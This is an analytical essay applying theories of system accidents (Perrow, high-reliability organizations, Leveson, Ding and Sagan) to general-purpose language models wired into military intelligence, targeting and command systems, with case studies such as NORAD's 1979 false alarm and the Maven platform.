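# Tight coupling and interactive complexity when general-purpose AI models are wired into weapons and command systems

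## What a system accident is, and where AI models sit in military decisions

In 2026 the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence analyst had relied on an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons. Officials found the error and called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), citing CNN.

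Such chatbots run on general-purpose AI models, usually large language models, which developers train on broad data and people use for many tasks the models weren't specifically built for. Armed forces are connecting these models to the systems they use to gather intelligence, choose targets and plan operations. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 covers uses from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). China's military wants much the same. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 to find out what it hopes to get from AI in command, surveillance and targeting.

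### Complexity and coupling

Much of the vocabulary for accidents in systems like these comes from the study of nuclear power. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and he summarizes it in *Accidents, Normal*. He sorts hazardous systems along two dimensions.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that are hard to see or understand at the time. A system with many parts can still be simple in this sense. When one station on an assembly line breaks down, it does not disturb unrelated stations in puzzling ways. Perrow calls such systems linear. A chemical plant that pipes waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex, because a fault in one stage can cause a problem in the other that is hard to explain.

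Complexity has several signs. One is a shared component, such as a generator that powers both the pumps and the alarms, so that a single fault disables both. Another is hidden feedback. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that controls designed to keep a plant stable can also conceal what is wrong with it. For example, automatic cooling can hold a failing part at its normal temperature, so operators learn of the problem only when the cooling reaches its limit. Indirect information makes this worse, because operators rarely see the process itself and have to infer its state from gauges and messages.

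Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed way, with little time or room to stop or make substitutions. SINTEF's example is just-in-time production, in which a company saves the cost of holding stock but suffers as soon as one link in the supply chain breaks. A tightly coupled system has few buffers. A buffer is anything that puts time, distance or an independent check between one step and the next.

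Perrow's full list of signs, in plainer words than his, looks like this:

| Dimension | Signs of danger | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Parts stand close together | Parts stand apart |
| | One component serves several functions | Each connection serves one function |
| | Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems are separate |
| | Substitutes are hard to find | Substitutes are easy to find |
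| | Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| | Controls interact | Each control has one purpose |
| | Operators get indirect information | Operators get direct information |
| | People understand the process poorly | People understand it well |
| Coupling | Work cannot wait | Work can wait |
| | Steps run in one order only | The order can change |
| | One method reaches the goal | Several methods do |
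| | Few spare supplies, machines or people | Spare capacity exists |
| | Only deliberate buffers exist | Others turn up by luck |
| | Only planned substitutes exist | Others turn up by luck |

The last rows on coupling matter a good deal for software. A tightly coupled system has only the buffers its designers thought of, while in a loosely coupled office someone may happen to be in the corridor and notice a problem.

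The two dimensions form a chart with four cells. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. If it gives way, nothing can stop the water, but what happened is clear. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its parts affect one another in unplanned ways, but a dean can retract a bad decision and another teacher can take over a class. A post office is linear and loosely coupled. Perrow puts weapon systems in the same dangerous cell as the nuclear plant.

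Systems do not sort neatly into the cells of Perrow's grid. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that the two dimensions are not independent, because tight links between parts produce interactive complexity. A system's position can also change. On Perrow's account, air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes put distance between aircraft. Placing a system also takes judgment, which can be wrong. SINTEF describes how the planners of a well operation at Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform, did not think the job particularly complex. The well then blew out, and the crew had to guess at its state from vague symptoms.

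### Component failures and system accidents

A system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, happens when several failures interact unexpectedly. Most accidents are instead component failures, in which one part breaks or one person makes a mistake, and the resulting harm is foreseeable.

A made-up case shows the difference. An artillery unit uses a digital map of friendly vehicles, and three small things are wrong on the same afternoon.

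- A supply convoy's location beacon has a weak battery and reports every ten minutes instead of every minute. This is harmless, because the convoy's planned route is on the map too.
- A flooded road forces the dispatcher to reroute the convoy. The link that should copy the new route to the artillery map is down for maintenance. This is harmless, because the beacon shows where the trucks are.
- The camera on a reconnaissance drone has fogged over, so vehicles appear without their markings. This is harmless, because the crew compares every sighting with the map.

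Now the drone finds unmarked vehicles on a road where the map shows no friendly forces. At 40 kilometres an hour, the trucks have covered more than six kilometres since the beacon last reported. The map correctly displays the last report it received, and the drone correctly shows vehicles, but each check relied on another that had stopped working unnoticed. This is interactive complexity. Whether anyone dies depends on how tightly the system is coupled. If the unit has to fire within ninety seconds, it shells its own supply trucks, but if it can wait ten minutes, the beacon reports again and the trucks appear on the map before anyone fires.

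The accident at Three Mile Island followed the same pattern. Perrow counts four failures there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators would have handled any one of them easily, but together they produced indications that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted.

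Standard risk analysis handles accidents of this kind badly, partly because a system has too many combinations of components for anyone to study them all. In the usual method, as SINTEF describes it, an analyst takes one component at a time and asks how it might fail. A system of 100 components needs 100 such inquiries, but it also contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and nearly four million sets of four.

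Normal accidents theory is Perrow's claim that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have system accidents, whatever the operators do. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though he thinks they are rare and component failures vastly more common. He excludes the Challenger space shuttle disaster, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because, in his view, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. By that standard, complicated software alone doesn't make a military blunder involving AI a system accident. If a model gives one wrong answer and an officer acts on it unchecked, that is closer to a component failure.

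A high-reliability organization, such as an aircraft carrier's crew, runs a hazardous technology for a long time with very few serious accidents. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers behind the idea, proposed that an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost every organization would pass this test, since one can imagine a catastrophe at every second of a dangerous activity. They would rather compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period. The two schools mainly disagree about whether these organizations' records refute Perrow or only show that their systems were less complex and less tightly coupled than the ones he had in mind.

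### From sensor to strike

The decision chain is the series of steps from sensor data through identification, target selection and approval to the use of force. Procedures differ between services and countries, and the steps often overlap, but the outline is consistent enough to show where a general-purpose model can be used.

The chain begins with drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages, shipping records and patrol reports, which together are more than people can read. A model can summarize this material, and the risk lies mostly in what the summary omits. In the artillery example, a summary that placed the convoy at a crossroads but left out the time stamp would make a nine-minute-old position look current.

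Next, analysts decide what the sensors have found, usually by fusing data from several sources. Schuler reports that the analyst in the Chinese ship case used the chatbot to combine open-source information with classified signals intelligence before it produced its conclusion about the cargo. An officer who receives a single merged finding cannot tell how many independent observations support it unless the software records the number.

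Staff then select targets, weighing what an attack would achieve, what harm it would do and which weapons are available. A model can propose targets from the fused picture or rank a list that people have drawn up. Approval normally belongs to a commander, with lawyers and other staff advising. Software at this stage is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally takes. But the commander judges from documents that a model may have written, including the orders themselves or the report that justifies them. In the ship case, the analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard report format, and the familiar layout apparently made them look like ordinary intelligence.

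The last role spans all the steps. A model can call other software to search a database, redirect a drone, or enter coordinates in a planning tool. It then works as an integration layer, a component through which systems not built to work together exchange information and instructions.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that automation can tighten coupling by speeding up actions and removing the time, visibility and opportunity that people need to step in. They also expect that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time in a crisis. If a model reduces an hour's reading to one minute, a headquarters can use the other fifty-nine minutes to check the result, or it can strike sooner. That choice depends on orders, habits and the enemy, and very little on the model.

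### How a language model differs from narrow software

A language model works on text that has a simple form inside the computer: a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, often with an element of chance, adds it to the string and repeats the computation. For a prompt *x*, the probability of an answer made of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is therefore a product of steps:

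P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

Developers set the parameters by training the model. They first train it on enormous quantities of text to make the token that actually came next more probable, and then on tasks and graded answers to make useful and correct responses more probable. Many recent models generate a long stretch of written reasoning in the same way before they answer. When a model operates other software, it generates a command as text and a surrounding program carries it out. This method is very capable, but it produces fluent sentences whether or not the documents in the prompt support them.

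Narrow software is software, with or without machine learning, that engineers build and test for one specified task. Its most basic difference from a general-purpose model is that the task is specified fully enough for testers to show that an output is wrong. A program that calculates the elevation of a gun, for example, has a right answer for every range, wind and charge. There is no single right answer to "summarize these forty reports for the commander", because two good officers would write different summaries. Users of a general-purpose model also set the task when they type the prompt, which may be long after testing has ended.

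Language models are also harder to inspect than rule-based systems. Horowitz and colleagues describe the older, rule-based AI that militaries have used for decades, including in nuclear operations, in which people write if-then rules that other people can read. A language model's parameters can also be examined, and researchers have learned to interpret some of what happens inside, but no engineer can tell from them how the model will treat a document it has never processed.

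A language model also accepts a far wider range of inputs than a gun program, which takes a handful of numbers within fixed limits. The model accepts any text, including text an enemy wrote. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any test programme to cover.

These contrasts are easy to overstate, because narrow software can also become too large to inspect fully. Horowitz and colleagues compare the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines of code, which NASA cleared of errors with great effort, with the more than 20 million in the F-35 fighter. A narrow image classifier that has learned from examples is about as opaque inside as a language model, but its range of outputs is small. If it can return only "truck", "tank" or "unknown", the designers of the next component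 know everything that component will ever receive from it, whereas a language model can pass on any sentence. This difference bears directly on interactive complexity and may be a better reason for concern than opacity alone.

A general-purpose model's breadth can also be useful, because the same connections that let faults interact can help someone discover them. Horowitz and colleagues point out that rule-based systems often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. The artillery map could not have shown that the road was flooded. A general-purpose model with access to the dispatcher's messages might have connected the reroute with the drone's sighting and flagged the unmarked vehicles as a possible convoy.

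### The question and the evidence

The question is whether an opaque, broadly capable component makes system accidents more likely than narrow software would in the same place, and which design choices reduce the danger. From theory we can learn which properties to look for, but not how much each one adds to the risk. Field studies show how skilled crews keep dangerous work safe, though the crews in the classic studies had no such models. Experiments can change one thing at a time, in a model's input or in the advice a person receives, but their settings are much simpler than a war. Safety engineering offers remedies that have worked on other hazards. The wars of 2026 provide real cases, but public accounts of them are incomplete and often rely on anonymous sources.

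Accident investigations go into the most detail, but Perrow distrusts them for two reasons. Investigators tend to blame the operators, which avoids a redesign. They also blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

The rarity of catastrophes makes these risks harder to judge. After a gas release from a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government looked for comparable releases in the United States. Perrow cites its finding of 17 in twenty years with the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because the other conditions present at Bhopal were absent each time, so an estimate based only on disasters would have put the danger at zero.

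## What the rival theories of accidents predict

There are four main types of theory about accidents with hazardous technology. The first attributes accidents to the structure of the system, the second to how people run it, the third to missing controls over how its parts interact, and the newest to decisions that officials and contractors made years before anyone used the equipment. All four were developed from older machinery, but each makes a testable prediction about general-purpose models in command systems.

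### Perrow's conflict over authority

*Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) summarizes Perrow's argument that system accidents are inevitable because of a conflict over who should be in charge. Where coupling is tight, a small mishap can grow into a disaster before anyone has time to confer, so someone at the centre needs the authority to impose a response at once. Where interactions are complex, the people at the centre don't understand what is going wrong, so operators close to the fault need freedom to investigate and improvise. A system with both properties needs both arrangements, and Perrow holds that no organization can provide them together.

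In the artillery example, the dispatcher knew about the flooded road and the battery commander had ninety seconds to fire. Letting every dispatcher halt the guns would save the convoy, but it would also spare many enemy targets on other days. By Perrow's reasoning, a language model would not remove this conflict, even though it could summarize the dispatcher's messages for the commander within seconds. The commander would be deciding from the summary, and only the dispatcher could tell that it was wrong.

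A test would compare two headquarters with the same work, deadlines and quality of staff, one using a general-purpose model and the other using narrow software. If the model makes interactions harder to follow, Perrow's theory implies that the first headquarters will have more accidents in which several small faults combine, and that better training will not close the gap. The gap should shrink when commanders have time to wait. It should also depend on how much of the system the model is connected to, because Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, argues that designers can make a system less vulnerable by splitting it into units joined by monitored links, though this makes it somewhat less efficient.

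### Culture, training and shifting authority

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organizations that seemed to avoid Perrow's conflict. According to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the researchers found that these organizations had technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning. Weick and his co-authors later described the attitude behind these traits. Staff expect failure and look for it, distrust simple explanations, keep close track of current operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to whoever has the relevant experience.

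High-reliability theorists reply to Perrow that authority can shift with conditions. The hierarchy normally decides, but in an emergency the decision passes to the person who understands the problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that long training and a shared culture give people common goals, so the organization can decentralize decisions without falling into chaos.

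Leveson and colleagues doubt that the arrangement would work as well elsewhere. They point out that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, but only because aborting is almost always safe there. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off. Command systems are often more like the airport, because holding fire is safe if the radar track is an airliner but can be fatal if it is a missile.

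If the high-reliability school is right, units using the same model under the same deadlines should have very different accident records, and the best-trained units should have hardly any accidents. But in the school's own writings, La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini described people who had nearly full technical knowledge of their work and whose processes had changed little over the years. A unit lacks both conditions if nobody can fully explain its model and the supplier replaces the model every few months. The theory therefore supports much less optimism about good crews when their equipment is opaque. If such crews nonetheless kept excellent records over many years, their practices would be more robust than the original researchers had reason to think.

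### Control over interactions

Leveson and colleagues think both schools confuse safety with reliability. A reliable component does what its specification requires, whereas a safe system avoids unacceptable losses, and either is possible without the other. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced brief false signals, which engineers knew to be normal. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The legs, the software and the engines all worked, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

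On this view, safety is a problem of control. Analysts write down the constraints that keep the system safe, such as the requirement that pilots in a combat zone be able to tell hostile targets from friendly ones. They then ask which person, procedure or device enforces each one. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint adequately. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a picture of the process it controls, and many accidents begin when that picture no longer matches the process. Where several controllers share a process, each may rely on another to deal with a problem.

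Leveson and colleagues also object to Perrow's vocabulary. They say he defines complexity loosely and mostly lists examples, while engineers distinguish several kinds of complexity (interactive, structural, dynamic) and several kinds of coupling (through time, control, data or structure). He also gives each industry a single position on his chart, although designs within an industry differ. For example, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers deliberately keep their designs loosely coupled. If they are right, we can judge the danger of using a general-purpose model in a command system only by knowing where that model's outputs go and what could block them.

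The claim that accidents come from unenforced constraints can't be tested after the fact, because any accident shows that some constraint went unenforced. To test it, analysts could list the constraints before a headquarters installs a model (for instance, that no target reaches the commander without the time and source of every sighting) and mark the ones that nothing enforces. Later accidents should mostly involve the marked constraints, and two headquarters with the same model but different controls should have different accident records. If accidents mostly happened where the analysts had found adequate controls, the method would have failed. The list is harder to write for a general-purpose model than for other systems because its outputs have no fixed range, but the difference is one of degree.

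The approach can also produce surprising results about management. In the group's model of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, pressure to speed up development seriously damaged safety but improved the schedule by less than 2 percent, because hurried work had to be redone. It would be useful to know whether the same holds for armed forces racing to adopt AI.

### Decisions made before anyone uses the system

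Ding argues that this attention to the people operating a system starts too late. Military software usually goes through a waterfall process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and users comment only during final testing, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

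Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Users get confusing displays, developers never learn how people will really use the product, and known faults stay in place because it's too late to fix them. He tests the idea on three American accidents and on the software behind the 2021 Kabul airlift. Since several theories can usually explain the same accident, he looks for evidence that only his can explain, such as a known flaw that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and was one that even a well-trained crew could not have overcome.

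For general-purpose models, this implies that most accidents will trace back to problems that users had reported, or would have reported if anyone had asked them. Programmes that bring operators in early and revise the product often should do better than those that don't. An accident caused by a combination of faults that user testing could not have revealed would instead support Perrow's theory.

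Commercial language models complicate this remedy. Developers make many of the important design choices before they have a military customer, and Ding notes that building operational feedback into off-the-shelf products may cost too much. He also favours frequent revision, which removes the stable technology that high-reliability researchers considered important. Monthly updates may fix a model's known faults quickly, but users will have less time to learn how each version behaves, and we can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

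Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are closer to Ding than to Perrow. They argue that people knew the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger and Three Mile Island, but social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting. They consider it a misconception that these were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. This directly challenges Perrow's founding example, Three Mile Island, but the challenge is perhaps weaker than it looks, because engineers can know every individual hazard in a plant without having thought of the combination that destroys it.

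Each camp would examine a different part of the Chinese ship case. Perrow would see mainly a component failure that didn't spread because loose coupling gave officials time to check. A high-reliability researcher would want to know who became suspicious and what habit led them to look again. Leveson would ask why nothing stopped a chatbot's conclusion from entering a standard intelligence report without a label, and Ding would ask who had approved the tool for analysts and whether any analyst had a say.

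### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons, is the best-known attempt to test the first two theories against each other. These weapons are a hard case for Perrow's theory, because if good organization can prevent accidents anywhere, it should have prevented them there. Nobody had stronger reasons to avoid an accident than the people in charge of the weapons, and the armed forces could drill and discipline their staff in ways that a power company can't.

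Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. He covers the Cuban missile crisis, and uses the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule in Greenland to examine whether backups make a system safer. He concludes that backup systems, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, puts the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. Engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted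 that nobody could reproduce the failure.

The display fed other headquarters automatically, so the same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary, a call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third caller told him that the other warning systems showed no attack.

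Harold Brown, the defense secretary, found this reassuring. In his report to Carter, attached to William Odom's memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), he wrote that officers noticed anomalies within sixty seconds. The warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. A conference of officers dismissed the threat in less than six minutes (a short historical entry, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes until NORAD was confident). Brown told Carter that the system corrects errors before they cascade, and that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the possibility of another such incident.

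Three more false alarms followed in May and June 1980. Test software played no part in the ones on 3 and 6 June, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's routine messages gave the number of approaching missiles as "000", and the fault turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Brown now told Carter to expect that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

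According to the National Security Archive, Sagan treats these events as normal accidents in a complex system. He thinks officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than admit that they had designed parts of the command system badly. He also points out that the officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or a political crisis had been under way.

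The sequence from 1979 to 1980 fits Perrow's theory well, since the repair closed one path to a false alarm and left others open. But the optimists have evidence too. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, so it had apparently learned something, and on every occasion people compared the warning with independent sensors and stopped. Leveson and colleagues remark that Sagan's collection of near misses can be read as a record of luck or as proof of a robust defence. Their own theory fits the 1979 case at least as well, because nothing enforced the rule that test data must stay out of the live display. So does Ding's, since Brown admits in his memo that bugs remained in the computer system. A single incident that fits all four theories is weak evidence for preferring any one of them.

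### Whether normal accidents theory can be wrong

The main philosophical complaint against Perrow is that no accident record would force him to give up his theory. The theory can explain any accident in a complex, tightly coupled system. If such a system has had no accident, he can say that the accident is still to come or that the system was less complex than it seemed.

A little probability shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of at least one in *T* years is then

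P = 1 − e^(−λ*T*)

For any rate above zero, the probability of at least one accident approaches certainty as *T* grows. The claim that an accident will happen sooner or later is therefore true of nearly any system, and an accident-free record of ordinary length can't refute it. Leveson and colleagues (2009) count more than sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation as evidence against Perrow. But if the true rate were one per century, the probability of sixty years without one would still be e^(−0.6), or about 55 percent, so the record rules out very little besides frequent detonations.

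Their comparison between industries is more damaging. Perrow puts commercial aircraft in the dangerous cell of his chart, yet they have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which he ranks fairly low, has a long history of deaths. Perrow could answer that he was classifying the kind of accident a system is prone to, and that mines mostly have component failures. That defence saves the theory but makes it less useful to anyone who wants to know which systems are dangerous. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory*, Andrew Hopkins likewise argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, leaves its concepts ill-defined, and seems to be wrong in some crucial respects.

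In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reprint, Perrow himself concedes that he may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would be circular. He suggested using stricter definitions and trying the scheme on systems he had not examined. Leveson and colleagues propose that researchers score each system's actual design, without regard to its industry. If researchers fixed the scores before looking at the accident record, the theory would be falsifiable, like an ordinary scientific claim.

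The high-reliability school has a similar weakness. Williams and Yampolskiy observe that its supporters can explain any accident by saying that the organization had stopped behaving like a high-reliability one. They also describe an attempt by Samir Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the schools by applying high-reliability theory to an organization's early years and Perrow's theory to the eventual accident. In their account, an organization starts with strict procedures and a good record. The good record makes people complacent, and local practice slowly departs from the written rules, which does no harm as long as the parts of the system can work independently. Then an emergency or a special mission requires the parts to work closely together again, and nobody is ready.

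Reconciling the two schools this way implies that accidents should cluster when the tempo of operations rises suddenly after a long quiet period. Neither school predicts this alone. A headquarters that has used a model for routine summaries in peacetime would be especially at risk in the first weeks of a war.

### From nuclear plants to AI

Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, applied Perrow's theory to military software before language models became common. Ding quotes his view that the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns by American Patriot missile batteries "illustrate how normal accidents also can occur in military systems". Ding partly disagrees, because soldiers and pilots already knew that the Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, extended the argument to AI in general and in 2018 urged regulators to prepare for "normal AI accidents".

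Williams and Yampolskiy tried to make the theory usable by engineers. They have an analyst rate how tightly an AI component is coupled to its surroundings and how complex the interactions are, and then look up the risk of a system accident in a table that they adapted from Shrivastava and colleagues:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
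| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

One risk classification scheme treats military expeditions as complex but loosely coupled, and rates their risk as medium. If a headquarters uses a language model to plan and strike so much faster that coupling becomes high, the rating rises to "catastrophic", even if the model adds no complexity. Tempo therefore matters as much as opacity in this scheme. The analyst also records four things, most of which a headquarters could measure: how long an output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often a person checks it, and how easily that person can correct a fault.

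The ratings are coarse, and the paper admits that the line between simple and complex is subjective. Such estimates can easily be wrong. The paper puts the most harm that a malicious person could do with a robot vacuum cleaner's navigation at a few hundred dollars, but a footnote reports that a similar robot had since become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and that paramedics had to help.

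*Technology and Tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes a hypothetical decision-support system for leaders deciding whether to use force. One set of models monitors sensor networks for departures from peacetime conditions, and another searches intelligence and news reports for anything unusual. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes both to the leader and to a third set of models that recommends what to do. An error in the analysis can therefore reach the leader twice, once directly and once inside a recommendation that seems to support it.

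The authors distinguish three kinds of complexity:

- Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from the links between components. In their example, the models that predict an enemy's movements learned from civilian data collected in peacetime, so they may fail just when the enemy starts behaving as it would in war.
- Software complexity comes from methods that people can't readily interpret. Users who don't know how a system reached its answer tend to trust it too much or too little.
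- Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale. Reports arrive with different delays, so a single recommendation may combine several different moments, much as the artillery map combined an old position with a new sighting.

Only the first of these is close to Perrow's concept. The second is about what users can know, and the third is partly about coupling. The division helps because each problem needs a different test, and a system could do well on one and badly on another. Assaad and Williams also say that a machine's unpredictability stays within the bounds of its purpose and capabilities, which is much less reassuring for a general-purpose model than for a program that classifies vehicles.

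In the view of Kroll and colleagues, replacing a dozen programs with one large model packs a vast array of components, inputs and human choices into one box. The system seems simpler because it has fewer components and fewer connections between them. An analyst who counted the arrows on a diagram would then score it as simpler than the old one, although the interactions have only moved inside the model, where nobody can see them.

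Dejan Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, makes the strongest claims about coupling. He argues that AI links areas of military work that used to be separate, and shortens the time for decisions until the person in charge is checking procedure instead of judging substance. An uncertain sensor reading that a model labels "hostile" may appear on shared displays across several levels of command, and everyone then starts from the label. He recommends deliberately adding delay and friction. Vuletić says these are conceptual propositions he has not tested. Horowitz and colleagues offer the main rival view, that automation could also give leaders more time. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by timing how long staff spend on a decision before and after they start using a model.

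### Why theory gives no accident rate

None of this work estimates how often a general-purpose model will contribute to an accident. Perrow's two dimensions can at best rank systems by danger, and a system one rank higher might be 1.1 times as dangerous or 100 times.

A ranking also cannot show whether the overall effect is good or bad. Suppose a model catches mistyped coordinates and forgotten reports, cutting a headquarters' ordinary errors from 100 a year to 60, but raises system accidents from one a year to two. Perrow would be right about the system accidents, but the headquarters might still be safer, depending on how much harm the errors and the accidents each cause.

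Direct measurement is possible in principle but requires a very large sample. If narrow software led to one wrongful strike in every 10,000 targeting decisions and a general-purpose model led to two, researchers would need roughly 235,000 comparable decisions with each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Near misses are more common and would give an answer sooner. But they often embarrass the people who know about them, and Sagan found that political manoeuvring and even cover-ups had limited what anyone learned from nuclear near misses.

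## What happens when one language model connects separate military systems

An analyst can't get an accident rate from theory but can still examine the connections between systems, where Perrow and Leveson both expect accidents to start. Engineers used to build each connection by hand. A language model can connect two systems whenever someone types a question that concerns both.

### Links with fixed formats

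Older military systems exchange short messages in fixed formats, where each field holds one kind of value, such as a time, a position or a count. American and allied aircraft, ships and air defences use messages of this kind to share the positions of objects they are tracking over a radio network called Link 16. If two systems use different formats, engineers write software to translate between them.

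*STITCHES SoS Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems* (Fortunato, 2016) explains that if N systems each keep their own format, every pair needs a translation, so the work grows with the square of N. If they all adopt a common standard, each system needs only a translation to and from that standard, but changing the standard takes enormous effort because everyone has to agree. STITCHES, funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a compromise in which engineers write a few translations between pairs of formats and software chains them together.

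In Fortunato's example, a sensor, a tracker and a display keep time differently. One rule sets the tracker's time to the sensor's time minus 17, and another sets the display's time to the sensor's time minus 36. Nobody has written a rule from tracker to display, so the software goes through the sensor:

*t*(display) = (*t*(tracker) + 17) − 36 = *t*(tracker) − 19

The answer is either always right or always wrong, and an engineer who doubts it can read the two rules. Anyone can also see beforehand what information will be lost. When Fortunato adds a better radar whose messages include an extra signature, the old tracker can still use the radar, but a written rule drops the signature. Defense Daily reports that the Air Force's chief architect compared STITCHES to Google Translate, except that STITCHES needs each translation only once.

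Such links can be very fast. DARPA (2020) describes how software sent a chosen plan to an automated fire control system, which used machine-to-machine messages over Link 16 to scramble fighters and intercept cruise missiles. Tight coupling in the decision chain is therefore older than language models. A fixed link's main weakness is that it carries only the kinds of information its designers anticipated, and in the artillery example no message had a field for a flooded road.

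### How a model makes the connection

Suppose an officer asks which enemy fuel depots near a certain bridge are in use. A program sends the model the question and a list of tools (searches and other functions it can call). The model generates a search request, and the program runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model may then use something from those results to query a second database. This accumulated text is the model's context, and any part of it can affect every word the model generates next. The model may output an answer for the officer or a command to another program, such as one to send a drone to look at a depot.

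Nobody has to write a translation between the two databases, because the model in effect produces a new one for each question. According to Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating CJADC2 Interoperability Factory*, generative AI can also read free text, assess it in the context of the mission and turn it into standard tactical messages. The format of these messages doesn't show the receiving system whether a value came from an instrument or from a model's reading of a paragraph.

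### Maven and the agent projects

The largest documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the software company Palantir later built the current platform. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A user can select a vehicle that image-recognition software has marked on a map, compare the aircraft that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the platform.

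Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts used to swivel between "eight disconnected screens". The figure is approximate: he has also spoken of eight or nine systems, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes it as "six, eight, ten".

Maven is built on a shared data layer that Palantir calls the Ontology. Palantir's *The Ontology system* describes how this layer turns records from many sources into common objects with properties and links. The layer also contains actions, which write changes back to operational systems in real time. The logic behind an action can be a simple rule, a conventional machine-learning model or a language model. People and AI agents work on the same objects.

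The language models sit on top of this layer. CSIS lists one tool that analyses uploaded documents, another for building assistants that can use an organization's data and tools, and a third for building functions that run on a language model. In March 2026, Palantir (2026) announced a conversational tool for its customers that answers questions by searching and filtering the objects and writing its own database queries.

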